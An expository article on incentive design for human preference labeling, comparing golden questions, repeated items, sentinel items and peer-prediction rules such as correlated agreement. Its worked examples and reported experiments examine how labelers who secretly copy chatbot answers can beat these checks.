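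Golden questions are hidden test items whose right answers the requester already knows. They reduce the number of checks needed by leaving out items with debatable answers. Liu and colleagues' paper on golden questions derives two criteria for choosing them. The answer should be highly certain, so that a miss indicates carelessness rather than a difference in taste. The question should also look like the ordinary items, so that labelers can't save their effort for the test. A few tens to about a hundred questions should be enough.

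To find such questions with less effort, the team suggests running a reward model over the unlabeled pairs and keeping those on which it is most confident. Experts can then review this shortlist. In most of the six preference datasets the team tested, the reward model's choice matched the recorded label more than 90% of the time for the most confident tenth of the pairs.

Repeated items need no answer key. The requester shows the labeler some pairs twice, mixed in with the rest, and counts how often the two choices agree. A careful labeler may occasionally change their mind, but one who flips a coin will agree with themselves only half the time. If careful labelers repeat 95% of their choices, the chance of agreement is (1 + 0.9η) / 2. The method works as well on close calls as on clear ones because it doesn't depend on other people sharing the labeler's taste. In the team's calculations,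 repeated items generally required fewer checks than comparisons with an expert, and the advantage was largest on the dataset with the most ambiguous pairs.

The requester must then turn the results into pay. A pass-or-fail contract offers a base payment plus a bonus for reaching a set score, while a linear contract raises the pay a little for each check that the labeler passes. Neither works as well as observing effort directly, because labelers dislike uncertain pay and the requester has to compensate them for the risk. (If labelers were indifferent to risk, a suitable linear contract would lose nothing.) The size of the loss depends on the number of checked items:

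- with a pass-or-fail bonus, it shrinks in proportion to 1 / √(n log n)
- with linear pay, it shrinks in proportion to 1 / n, and no contract can shrink it at a faster rate

Going from 100 to 400 checked items therefore cuts the loss by a factor of about 2.3 under the bonus and by a factor of four under linear pay. The loss falls more slowly under the bonus because the bonus has a pass mark and linear pay does not. As the test becomes more precise, a labeler can aim closer to the pass mark and save effort without much risk of missing it, so some chance of failure always remains.

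The golden-questions team also ran an experiment with 90 people on Prolific. Participants chose the safer answer in each of nine pairs. Two of the pairs were test questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus of half the base payment. For 45 people, these were golden questions that the team had picked with a reward model. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added sentence telling them which answer to select, a common kind of attention check in surveys.

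| Type of test question | Accuracy on the other seven items, if the labeler passed | Accuracy if the labeler failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden question | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Explicit instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Golden questions separated good labelers from poor ones somewhat better. The evidence is slight, since the gaps differ by four points and one item out of seven is worth 14. Everybody could earn the bonus, so the experiment can't show whether it made anyone work harder. The experiment therefore tested golden questions only as a way to sort labelers, while in the theory they also serve to motivate effort.

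### When the shortcut gives good answers

The theory assumes that labelers who save effort answer at random, but a delegator's answers come from a language model, which does well on the items that make good golden questions. This is clearest when a reward model selects the questions, because a chatbot will probably also be right about the pairs on which the reward model is most confident. In the Prolific experiment, a reward model put the probability of the preferred answer above 99.99% for both golden questions. A reward model also strongly agreed with the recorded labels on the seven ordinary items, so a participant who copied a chatbot throughout might well have ended up among the best labelers.

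Suppose a careful person gets 90% of the golden questions right, missing the rest because of tiredness or an unusual opinion, and a chatbot gets 95% right. The requester pays a bonus for a score of at least 90%.

| Labeler | Chance of passing with 20 questions | Chance of passing with 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Careful person | 68% | 58% |
| Person copying the chatbot | 92% | 99% |
| Person clicking at random | 0.02% | practically zero |

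The test excludes almost all random clickers, but it favours the delegator over the careful, honest labeler. Adding questions increases this bias, because a longer test measures accuracy more precisely and the chatbot is more accurate. Lowering the pass mark to 16 out of 20 would let through 96% of careful labelers, along with more than 99% of delegators. Linear pay has the same flaw, since it gives the delegator 95% of the maximum and the careful labeler 90%. The requester could treat very high scores as suspicious, but that would penalise the most attentive labelers.

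Real labelers can fall much further behind than this. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) describes a project that spent almost £800 on human judgments of summaries. The researchers included a deliberately simple, visible attention check and offered a bonus for passing it. Only 24% of the crowdworkers passed, while two language models, Gemma 3 and o3-mini, both passed. Filtering by this check would have rejected most of the crowdworkers and accepted anyone who had asked either model for the answer.

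Repeating items doesn't catch delegators either, because it detects inattention, which a delegator's labels don't show. A chatbot's verdicts vary somewhat from one conversation to the next, but it doesn't get tired. Suppose that careful people repeat 90% of their choices and that a chatbot, asked twice, repeats 97%. A requester who calibrates the formula to careful people would then estimate the delegator's effort at about 118% of full attention.

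Liu and colleagues note in their contract analysis that a pass-or-fail bonus would work far better if labelers could choose only among a few distinct levels of effort. Its loss would then shrink exponentially as the number of checks grew. Delegating is closer to an all-or-nothing choice of this kind than to a gradual drop in effort. But the faster rate requires checks on which honest effort scores higher than delegation, and the usual golden questions don't provide that.

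In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) made the model of effort more realistic by letting the worker secretly choose a technology as well as an effort level. The worker switches technology when the share of the reward passes a threshold. Sreenivas and Larson checked the theory with pairs of open-weight language models and learning algorithms in place of human workers. But a contract like theirs pays for the quality of the output, so it gives no reason to exclude a chatbot whose output is good. A requester who wants human judgment needs to pay for something other than output quality.

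### Questions that models get wrong

An obvious response is to test labelers on items that a language model gets wrong. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) develops the theory for a related problem, in which the requester openly gives labelers an AI assistant and wants them to catch its mistakes. The paper first proves that pay based on accuracy becomes prohibitively expensive as the assistant improves.

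In a simple version of their model, a labeler who puts effort e into an item catches a share e of the assistant's errors, at a personal cost of e²/2 dollars. If the assistant is wrong on a share p of the items and the requester pays R dollars for each correct label, the labeler's best choice is e = R × p. Effort makes a difference only on the items the assistant gets wrong, so a more accurate assistant reduces the reward for effort. Catching 80% of the errors costs the labeler 32 cents an item. To get the labeler to do this, the requester must pay $8 per correct label if the assistant is wrong on 10% of items and $80 if it is wrong on 1%.

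If labelers are indifferent to risk and pay is linear in the number of correct answers, the required pay grows at least in proportion to 1/p. More complicated rules, among which Yin and colleagues include payment by golden questions, can't keep the required pay from growing without limit. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes an earlier form of this result, which the business-school professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found and call the human-AI contracting paradox. A company might rationally prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people alert.

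Yin and colleagues propose planting "sentinel" items, where the assistant's answer is wrong and the requester knows the right one. The labeler earns a bonus b for each sentinel item answered correctly. If a share s of the items are sentinels, the labeler's best choice in the simple model becomes e = s × b, which no longer depends on how good the assistant is. With one sentinel in ten and a bonus of $8, the labeler again catches 80% of the errors. The bonuses now cost the requester an average of 64 cents per item, even if the assistant almost never errs on its own.

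The requester can create sentinels by altering the assistant's output or by reusing old mistakes that people have since corrected. Yin and colleagues argue that labelers would struggle to recognise either kind without checking the answer. In simulations on existing survey and protein data, a system built around sentinels cost 70 to 80% less than the alternatives for the same precision. No paid labelers took part, and the simulated ones responded to bonuses exactly as the formula assumes, so the savings follow from the theory and don't test it.

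Delegation is harder to deal with because the requester has no control over a chatbot that the labeler consults in secret. The requester can only search for items that chatbots get wrong by themselves. Yin and colleagues mention this option but consider it less attractive because such items may differ from the rest of the data.

If a requester can find questions that people usually get right and chatbots usually get wrong, they need very few of them. Suppose that careful people answer 85% of these questions correctly and a chatbot answers 20% correctly. With ten questions and a pass mark of seven, 95% of careful labelers pass, compared with fewer than one in a thousand delegators. About 17% of random clickers would also pass, so the requester should keep some ordinary golden questions as well. This is the only measure in this section in which copying a chatbot lowers a labeler's score.

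Suitable test questions are hard to find. For preference labels, they must be comparisons on which careful people overwhelmingly agree and chatbots choose the other answer. Known biases, such as models' tendency to favour answers they wrote themselves, suggest where to look. But a reward model can't be trusted to pick the questions, so the requester needs verdicts from people who certainly worked unaided, which means paying for supervised labeling first. Labelers also use different chatbots, which don't all make the same mistakes, and a new release may correctly answer questions that the previous one got wrong. The requester would have to keep retesting the questions against current models, and would probably find fewer usable ones each time.

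Even a good supply of test questions would cover only comparisons that have a right answer. Requesters buy preference labels largely for comparisons where careful people disagree and no answer key can exist. A requester can check those labels against little except what other labelers chose.

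## The case for paying labelers by their agreement with one another: peer prediction

Peer prediction is a family of payment rules that score a labeler by how their labels relate to other people's labels on the same items. It needs neither an answer key nor written text to examine, so a requester can use it on preference labels. It aims to remove the incentive to cheat, which is more ambitious than catching cheats. Under the right rule, every shortcut would pay less than doing the work properly, so even a labeler who cares only about money would do it properly.

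### Why paying for matches is not enough

The simplest rule is output agreement, which pays two labelers when they give the same answer to the same item. The ESP game, an early online game for labeling images, rewarded players this way. Its weakness is that labelers can match every time if they all give one fixed answer to every item.

Output agreement also discourages honest people from reporting unusual opinions. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) illustrates this with customers who review products. Half of the products are good, and a customer has a good experience with 85% of good products and 45% of bad ones. Before trying a product, a customer sees a 65% chance that the next customer will like it. After a bad experience, she lowers that estimate to 54%. Because this is still more than half, she should report a good experience if she is paid only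 for matching the next customer's report.

Miller and colleagues proposed a remedy they named peer prediction, which pays a customer for a forecast. She reports only her own experience with a product, and the website that collects the reviews turns her report into a forecast of what another customer will say about the same product. A report of "good" becomes a forecast of 71% good and 29% bad, while a report of "bad" becomes 54% good and 46% bad. Her pay depends on how well the forecast fits the other customer's report.

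The website grades the forecast with a proper scoring rule, a formula under which people expect the highest score when the forecast matches what they believe. The logarithmic rule, for instance, scores a forecast by the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual outcome. The score is −0.34 if that probability was 71% and −1.24 if it was 29%.

| What the customer experienced | Expected score if she reports "good" | Expected score if she reports "bad" |
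|---|---|---|
| Good | −0.60 | −0.66 |
| Bad | −0.75 | −0.69 |

Honesty pays better in both rows. The scores are negative, but adding a constant to all of them makes the payments positive without changing the incentives. The calculation assumes that the other customer is honest too. Honest reporting is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing their own behaviour if everyone else's stays the same.

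Multiplying all the scores by a large enough number also makes effort worthwhile, but that number may be very large. A customer who never tries the product does best by reporting "good", with an expected score of −0.656. One who tries it and reports honestly can expect −0.632. If trying the product costs her the equivalent of 50 cents, each point must be worth about $21. A report of "good" would then earn her about $19 more if the other customer agreed than if they didn't. Miller and colleagues suggest averaging over several other reviewers, which removes some of this luck but not the part that comes from the product itself.

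The website can compute the forecasts only if it already knows how common good products are and how often each kind of product pleases people. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating both from past ratings. A requester could do the same with old preference labels, but only if it trusted that those labelers had been careful.

A more serious problem is that honesty isn't the only equilibrium. If everyone always reports "good", each customer scores −0.34 every time, above the honest average of −0.63, and nobody gains by reporting anything else. Economists call such an equilibrium uninformative, because the reports don't depend on what anyone saw. Miller and colleagues note that reviewers can't all earn more this way if they have to fund one another's payments. But they would still save themselves the effort. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues,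 2016) cites a 2005 proof that no rule can avoid this problem when two people answer a single yes-or-no question and report only their answers.

### Replacing prior knowledge with many items

*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes two ways to do without the prior knowledge. A requester can ask people to give their own answers and also predict others' answers, as in the Bayesian truth serum. Or the requester can give each person many similar items and work out from the reports how often people agree by chance.

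Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, showed that using many items also deals with the uninformative equilibria. They had in mind online courses in which students grade one another's work. Their rule pays a grader for agreeing with a peer on a shared item, then subtracts the agreement expected if both had graded at random in their usual proportions. Two graders who call everything good always agree, but they would be expected to agree just as often by chance, so they earn nothing. A grader who answers at random also earns nothing on average.

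With this rule, working hard and reporting honestly is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium pays anyone more. This holds even if people differ in ability and vary their strategy from item to item. The proof covers only questions with two possible answers and assumes that someone who makes no effort does no better than a coin toss.

### Correlated agreement, step by step

Shnayder and colleagues extended the rule to questions with any number of answers and called the result correlated agreement. Suppose two careful labelers judge whether each of a model's answers gives harmful advice. Both say no on 75% of items, both say yes on 15%, and they disagree on the remaining 10%, with each saying no in half of the disagreements. Each labeler then says no 80% of the time.

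The requester begins with the delta matrix, which compares how often each pair of answers occurs with how often it would occur if the two labelers answered independently:

Δ(i, j) = P(i, j) − P(i) × P(j)

| First labeler, second labeler | How often it occurs | How often by chance | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No, no | 75% | 64% | +0.11 |
| Yes, yes | 15% | 4% | +0.11 |
| No, yes | 5% | 16% | −0.11 |
| Yes, no | 5% | 16% | −0.11 |

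The sign rule uses this table to define agreement. A pair of answers counts as a match and scores 1 if its Δ is positive, and scores 0 otherwise. Here only identical answers match, as with any yes-or-no question on which careful people tend to agree.

The sign rule matters on rating scales. If one grader gives an essay one point out of five, a peer becomes more likely to give it one or two points, so the sign rule counts both pairs as matches. Under a rule that paid only for identical grades, graders could earn more by agreeing to write "one" whenever they thought one or two. In 325,523 peer grades from online courses, Shnayder and colleagues found that rewarding only identical grades was safe for about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and for none with more than three.

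Once the labels are in, the requester picks a bonus item that both labelers have answered. It also picks two penalty items, a different one for each labeler. Both labelers receive

score = match on the bonus item − match between their answers to the two penalty items

The penalty compares one labeler's answer about one item with the other labeler's answer about a different item, so any match comes from the labelers' general habits. Labelers must not know which items will be used for the penalty, or they could answer those items differently.

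Careful labelers match on 90% of bonus items and 68% of penalty pairs, so their average score is 0.90 − 0.68 = 0.22. Two labelers who always answer "no", the majority answer, match on every bonus item and every penalty pair, so they score 0. A labeler who always answers "no" and is paired with a careful one matches 80% of the time on both, and also scores 0. Under output agreement, the two who always answer "no" would be paid for 100% of items and the careful pair for 90%.

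Correlated agreement also rewards honest reports of minority opinions. The customer with the bad experience expects a peer to report "bad" 46% of the time about the same product and 35% of the time about another, so reporting "bad" earns her 0.46 − 0.35 = 0.11 on average. Reporting "good" would earn her 0.54 − 0.65 = −0.11.

If the requester doesn't know the signs of the delta matrix, it can estimate them from the reports. It splits the items in half and uses the signs estimated from each half to score the other, so no answer affects the rule used to score it. With enough items, the guarantee still holds to within a small margin of error.

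### What the rule guarantees

Shnayder and colleagues call their guarantee informed truthfulness. It means that no combination of strategies pays more on average than everyone reporting honestly, and any strategy that ignores the labeler's signal pays strictly less. Honest labelers collect all the positive entries of the delta matrix and none of the negative ones, and no other strategy can collect more. A labeler who ignores their signal collects whole rows, which add up to zero. Other strategies that use the signal, such as everyone swapping yes and no, may tie with honest reporting.

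Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, linked rules of this kind to mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. The expected score of two honest labelers under correlated agreement is

½ × the sum, over all pairs of answers, of |P(i, j) − P(i) × P(j)|

which is half of one version of mutual information. A labeler who randomises, merges or ignores what they have seen can only make their report less informative about a peer's answers. Their pay therefore falls.

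The guarantee holds on average, but individual scores are noisy. If honest labelers average 0.125 per item, an honest labeler must label roughly 120 items before their own average is likely to be distinguishable from zero. On close calls, where opinion always splits 60 to 40, the honest average may be only 0.02, and the labeler needs about 5,000 items.

The rule can also fail when labelers' tastes differ, because it requires every pair of labelers to have the same pattern of signs in its delta matrix. Suppose most labelers prefer long answers and one sincerely prefers short ones. If that person agrees with peers on 40% of shared items and 50% of penalty pairs, answering honestly loses them an average of 0.1 per item, even though requesters buy preference labels partly to learn about such people.

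### When both labelers ask the same chatbot

All these results assume, as Kong and Schoenebeck openly state, that a person who makes no effort receives a useless signal that is independent of everyone else's. This is true of someone who clicks at random, but not of labelers who ask the same language model.

Suppose the right answer is A on half the items and B on the rest, and two honest labelers are each right 75% of the time, with independent errors. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 62.5% of shared items (0.75² + 0.25²). On penalty pairs they match half the time, so each scores 0.625 − 0.5 = 0.125 on average.

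Suppose both labelers copy a chatbot that chooses A on half of the items and always gives the same verdict on the same item. They agree on every shared item and on half of the penalty pairs, so each scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. They earn four times as much as the honest pair for almost no work. The chatbot's accuracy doesn't affect the score. They would still score 0.5 if it chose according to whether the prompt contained an even number of letters.

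Real labelers would also earn less than the copiers. The 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's labelers would give them a score of 0.226 on balanced items. The copiers don't need to use the same chatbot, either. In the example, copiers using two different chatbots earn more than honest labelers if the chatbots agree on more than 62.5% of items.

Informed truthfulness compares honesty with other ways of using the same signal, so the example doesn't contradict it. A labeler who copies a chatbot has obtained a different signal and is reporting it faithfully. Shnayder and colleagues acknowledge this gap and mention students who might grade an essay by its length. They note that labelers have no reason to switch signals as long as the positive entries of the delta matrix have a larger sum for the intended signal than for any alternative. In the example, the sums are 0.125 for careful thought and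 0.5 for the chatbot.

How much a copier earns depends on how many others copy. Suppose the chatbot is right on 60% of items and its errors are independent of the honest labelers' errors.

| Share of peers who copy the chatbot | Average score of an honest labeler | Average score of a copier |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.125 | 0.050 |
| 10% | 0.118 | 0.095 |
| 20% | 0.110 | 0.140 |
| 50% | 0.088 | 0.275 |
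| 100% | 0.050 | 0.500 |

Copying pays more than honest labeling once about 14% of peers copy, even before counting the effort it saves. If the chatbot is right 75% of the time, like the honest labelers, a lone copier earns as much as an honest labeler, and more as soon as anyone else copies. So correlated agreement can keep copying unprofitable if few people do it and chatbots are clearly worse than people at the task, but otherwise the payments encourage copying.

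### Coordinating on cheap signals

This problem predates chatbots. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) described it in peer grading in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*. A student who glances at an essay can see its length, formatting and some of its grammatical mistakes. These features may have little to do with the essay's quality, but other students can see them too, so students could coordinate by basing their grades on them.

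They proved that this affects a very broad class of payment rules, including every rule that relies only on people's reports and needs no prior knowledge of how those reports are distributed. For any such rule, there are situations in which everybody would be better off if they all reported a low-effort signal. Suppose that signal has exactly the same statistical pattern as the careful one. The rule then pays the same for both, and reporting the low-effort signal saves work. Honest reporting can still leave people better off in other situations, but only if careful opinions earn enough extra to cover the work of forming them.

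A chatbot makes this coordination much easier. A student who grades by length gains little if the others grade by spelling, so a class would have to agree on one shortcut. Labelers who each ask a chatbot to save time give matching answers without arranging anything. Miller and colleagues proposed to deter collusion by choosing each person's peer at random after the reports are in, but that doesn't help when almost any peer may have asked the same model.

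Even a labeler who has formed an opinion may have reason to report a different one. Miller and colleagues warned that people who have some other clue to what a peer will say may shade their reports towards it, and compared them to employees who tell the boss what the boss already thinks. In the example with the 60% accurate chatbot, a labeler might prefer A on an item where the chatbot picks B. If a fifth of peers copy the chatbot, a peer will choose B with 53% probability, so reporting B pays better.

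### Checking some items against trusted labels

Gao and colleagues proposed having trusted people, such as teaching assistants, evaluate a random share of the items. On those items, a labeler's pay depends on agreement with the trusted evaluation. On the rest, the requester can either use peer prediction or pay a flat amount.

Suppose thinking an item through costs a labeler 50 cents, and the requester pays $20 for matching an expert who is always right. Careful labelers are right 75% of the time and the chatbot 60%, so effort raises the expected bonus on a checked item by $3. If unchecked items earn flat pay, effort is worthwhile once the requester checks slightly more than one item in six, regardless of what other labelers do.

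Using peer prediction to pay for unchecked items means the requester must check more items than under flat pay. Suppose peer prediction pays $20 a point and everyone currently copies the chatbot. A labeler who starts thinking for themselves loses $9 on each unchecked item, because they no longer match their peers. To offset that loss, the requester would have to check about 79% of the items. Gao and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, flat pay never requires more checks than any of the peer prediction rules they examined, including correlated agreement, and gives a stronger guarantee.

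Dasgupta and Ghosh dismissed random checks as too wasteful at the scale needed. They showed that under their rule, even a tiny chance of being compared with a trusted, careful evaluator on each item makes honesty essentially the only equilibrium. But that result assumes that lazy labelers answer by tossing coins. When everyone copies the same chatbot, a small chance of being compared with an honest peer can't outweigh the 0.5 that copiers earn from one another.

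A cheaper design, which Gao and colleagues credit to de Alfaro and others, arranges people in layers. Experts check only the top layer, and everyone below earns money by agreeing with someone in the layer above. Each labeler's peer then has a reason to be honest, so in the example a copier earns 0.05 and an honest labeler 0.125. The design works only if everyone knows which layer they are in.

Checks against trusted labels have the same weakness as golden questions, since they reward whoever is right more often. If the chatbot is right 70% of the time, the requester must check half the items to make effort worthwhile for labelers, and at 75% no amount of checking is enough. Gao and colleagues accept this because a requester has no reason to want the careful signal if the low-effort one tracks quality perfectly. A requester buying human preferences may still want the careful signal for comparisons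 on which people disagree.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that standard peer prediction fails when labelers can coordinate on a language model's answers. They keep the correlated agreement mechanism, but the requester also collects the model's labels and credits labelers only for agreement that the model's labels don't explain.

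## Paying only for what a language model could not supply

A requester can consult a chatbot, as labelers do, to estimate how much agreement copying alone would produce. Zhang and colleagues use this idea in a scoring rule called conditioned correlated agreement. Labeling the 10,461 comparisons in their largest dataset with a model would cost about $100, at under a cent per label. But the requester needs a good guess at which models the labelers consult.

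### Scoring within groups of items

Call the label from the requester's model Z. The requester sorts the items by Z, so that a set of A-or-B comparisons splits into one group where the model chose A and another where it chose B. Then it scores each labeler within each group:

1. Take an item that the labeler has answered and pick, at random, a peer who answered it too. If their answers match, add 1.
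2. Pick, at random, another item from the same group that the peer has answered. If the peer's answer to it matches the labeler's answer to the first item, subtract 1.
3. Do this for all the labeler's items in the group and take the average.
4. Combine the group averages, weighting each group by its share of all items.

The main change from ordinary correlated agreement is in the second step, where the comparison item must have the same Z. On a rating scale, the sign rule still determines which pairs of answers count as matches, but each value of Z has its own table of signs.

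In the earlier example, A is the right answer on half the items and honest labelers are right 75% of the time. Suppose the requester's model is right 80% of the time and all errors are independent. Among the items where the model chose A, an honest labeler chooses A 65% of the time (0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 25%). Two honest labelers agree on 62.5% of shared items, as before. Their answers match 54.5% of the time on two different items from this group (0.65² + 0.35²). Each labeler therefore scores 0.625 − 0.545 = 0.08 on average.

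A labeler who copies the model chooses A on every item in this group. Another copier gives the same answer on the shared item and on every other item in the group, so both score 1 − 1 = 0. An honest peer chooses A 65% of the time, whether on the shared item or another one, so the copier's average score against that peer is also 0.

The next table returns to the weaker chatbot of the previous section, which was right on 60% of items, and compares the two rules.

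| Share of peers who copy | Honest labeler, ordinary rule | Copier, ordinary rule | Honest labeler, conditioned rule | Copier, conditioned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.125 | 0.050 | 0.120 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.110 | 0.140 | 0.096 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.088 | 0.275 | 0.060 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.050 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |

Honest labelers give up very little when few people copy, and copying earns nothing however many do it. But as the bottom row shows, an honest labeler also earns nothing if everyone else copies. Universal copying is therefore still an equilibrium, since nobody gains by being the first to stop. Mixing in trusted labelers would help. If one peer in five is certain to work honestly, an honest labeler can count on at least 0.024 per item.

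### What the guarantees depend on

How much the rule guarantees depends on how labelers cheat. Zhang and colleagues call a strategy naive if the labeler reports an honest opinion with some probability below 100% and otherwise reports something unrelated to that opinion, such as a random choice or a chatbot's answer. Copying everything is naive, and so is thinking through half of the items and copying the rest. The definition excludes labelers who form an opinion on every item and then combine it with a chatbot's answer.

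A guarantee that covers every strategy requires two strong assumptions:

- Once the requester knows Z, the answer from a labeler's chatbot reveals almost nothing more about the right answer.
- Once the requester knows both Z and the right answer, the answer from one labeler's chatbot reveals almost nothing about the answer from another's.

If both hold, no strategy can beat honest reporting by more than a small margin. If the honest score exceeds that margin, every naive strategy also earns strictly less than honesty. The margin is the sum of the leftover dependence over all combinations of answers, so it grows quickly with the number of possible answers. With two possible answers and an honest score of 0.08, the margin stays below the honest score only if the leftover dependence for each combination is under about 0.003. With five possible answers and the correlation found among people in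 the preference data, that limit is about 0.0003.

Zhang and colleagues also used an example to prove that the strong assumptions are necessary. In it, one labeler's careful opinion predicts the other's perfectly when it is "no" but less well when it is "yes". Their chatbots' answers have the opposite pattern. If both labelers report "no" only when their own opinion and the chatbot's answer are both "no", they always agree. In one version, they score 0.32 each this way, compared with 0.28 for reporting honestly.

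The paper's model rules out this example, because each labeler's opinion depends on the chatbot's answer even after the right answer is fixed. But the conclusion still holds, because a shared quirk that the requester doesn't see is enough to make honesty less than optimal. Suppose the labelers' chatbot declines to judge 3% of comparisons, for reasons unrelated to which answer is better, while the requester's model judges them all. Labelers could agree to answer B whenever the chatbot declines and to answer honestly otherwise. If the requester's model is right 80% of the time, they would score 0.093 instead of 0.08.

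Zhang and colleagues consider such blends impractical and closer to malice than to laziness. That is fair for a prearranged scheme, which takes more work than labeling honestly. But a labeler also blends their own judgment with a model's when they think about an item, ask a chatbot for a second opinion and sometimes defer to it, and people do this without trying to game a score.

A weaker assumption is enough if honesty only has to pay more than every naive strategy. Among items with the same Z, the answers of two honest labelers must be more strongly related than those of two copiers, or those of a copier and an honest labeler.

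The strength of a relationship here means

I = the sum, over the values of Z, of P(Z) × the sum, over all pairs of answers, of |P(i, j | Z) − P(i | Z) × P(j | Z)|

In the example with the 80% accurate model, I is 0.16 for two honest labelers, which is twice their score. The paper treats I as the score, but the rule counts only the positive differences, which are half of the total. This slip doesn't affect which strategy earns more.

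Some requesters must estimate the table of signs from labels that may include copied ones. If the strong assumptions hold exactly, copiers who distort the table can't score higher than everyone would by reporting honestly under the correct table.

### When the same chatbot gives different answers

A chatbot may choose A in one conversation and B in the next, so a copier's label won't always match the requester's. Suppose the chatbot always gives the same answer on 80% of items, where it is right 87.5% of the time, and chooses between A and B at random on the other 20%. It is still right 80% of the time overall, and honest labelers still earn 0.08.

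In the group where Z is A, a copier now sometimes submits B. This happens only on coin-flip items, where a second copier is also more likely to submit B. Their answers are therefore related even within the group, and two copiers score 0.08 each, the same as two honest labelers. A copier whose peers are all honest scores 0.03.

In this example, honesty pays more than joint copying only if the chatbot's error rate exceeds the share of items on which its answers vary. The requester is therefore better off when the chatbot repeats the same mistakes than when its answers are erratic. If the requester asked its model about each item three times and grouped the items by the tally, two copiers' scores would fall to about 0.024, while honest labelers would still get 0.072. Zhang and colleagues used only one answer from the model as Z.

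### A smaller reward as models improve

If honest labelers are right 75% of the time and the requester's model is right with probability a, the honest score is

a × (1 − a) / 2

The product a × (1 − a) measures how mixed each group is. If the model is always right, every item in the A group is an A item, and people's agreement about those items adds no information to the model's label. A more accurate model therefore leaves less information to pay people for.

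| Model's accuracy | Honest score per item | Items needed before an honest average is likely to be distinguishable from zero | Bonus per point needed to cover 50 cents of effort per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.120 | about 130 | $4.17 |
| 80% | 0.080 | about 300 | $6.25 |
| 90% | 0.045 | about 900 | $11.11 |
| 95% | 0.024 | about 3,000 | $21.05 |
| 99% | 0.005 | over 60,000 | $101 |

The score on any single item is −1, 0 or 1, so with a model that is right 99% of the time, a labeler could gain or lose about $100 on one comparison, almost entirely by luck. Comparing each answer with many peers and many other items would reduce the noise but not the required bonus. Yin and colleagues found a similar problem with pay based on accuracy.

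For preference labels, accuracy means how well the model predicts the view that careful people share. A model could be excellent at mathematics and still predict this view poorly, and the reward for honesty would then remain substantial. Labelers earn nothing under this rule for reporting purely personal taste, because no peer's answer reflects it.

The rule also pays people for making the same mistake. If most labelers prefer a confident answer that contains a factual error, and the model prefers the correct one, their shared mistake counts as valuable human information. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method could reward false correlations once models greatly surpass people. They intend it for subjective questions, or for tasks where human experts set the standard.

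### Which assumptions held in real data

Zhang and colleagues checked their assumptions on two datasets of existing human labels. In one, Mechanical Turk workers judged whether each of 3,459 social media comments was hateful, offensive or toxic, with five workers per comment. The other contained the 10,461 preference comparisons. Two ordinary labelers and two experts, all from Prolific, rated each pair of answers on a five-point scale from "A clearly better" to "B clearly better".

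GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and three small open-weight models from the Gemma, Phi and Mistral families then labeled every item three times. One answer served as the requester's Z and the other two as the answers of two copiers. Two randomly chosen human labels represented two honest labelers.

The strong assumptions failed even when all three answers came from the same model, because the copiers' answers were still related to each other and to the human labels after the team grouped the items by Z. When Z came from a different model, the remaining relationship between copied and human labels was often much stronger. The team concluded that catching people who blend their own opinions with a chatbot's might require checking many items against the truth.

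The weaker assumption did much better. With the right model as Z, two people were more strongly related than a copier and a person in every dataset, and more strongly related than two copiers in every case except GPT-4 on preference comparisons.

| Model | Two people, preferences | Two copiers, preferences | Two people, hatefulness | Two copiers, hatefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.225 | 0.256 | 0.165 | 0.029 |
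| GPT-3.5 | 0.267 | 0.226 | 0.192 | 0.032 |
| Mistral | 0.286 | 0.235 | 0.164 | 0.041 |
| Gemma | 0.283 | 0.245 | 0.166 | 0.076 |
| Phi | 0.284 | 0.248 | 0.175 | 0.080 |

The figures are values of I, so the corresponding scores are half as large. On hatefulness, honest people's labels were at least twice as strongly related as copiers' labels for every model. On preferences, the margin was small at best. If everyone had copied GPT-4, they would have earned slightly more than by giving honest opinions, even though the requester had conditioned on GPT-4 itself. This exception is more worrying than one failure among many comparisons would suggest, because preference labels matter most for training chatbots and GPT-4 was the strongest of the five models.

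### How well the score identified simulated cheaters

The team also tested whether the score could identify cheaters. Nobody knows who cheated in a real dataset, so the team treated the recorded labels as honest and replaced some labelers with simulated ones. Up to 20% of the crowd copied a language model on every item, up to 20% chose labels at random in the dataset's usual proportions, and up to another 20% gave the most common answer on 90% of items and a random one on the rest.

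They measured success by the AUC, the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen honest labeler above a randomly chosen cheater. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Dawid-Skene is a statistical model that estimates each labeler's reliability from the labels alone. The averages below are for the preference data, with Z and the copied answers from the same model.

| Model that cheaters copied | Plain agreement | Ordinary correlated agreement | Dawid-Skene | Conditioned correlated agreement |
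|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Mistral | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Gemma | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Phi | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

With GPT-4, the conditioned score did much better than the other methods in the table. In the worst tenth of trials, the other methods had AUCs of 0.43 or less, which means cheaters usually outranked honest labelers, while the conditioned score's AUC could be as high as 0.77. With the four weaker models, Dawid-Skene did as well as the conditioned score or better, without needing any model labels.

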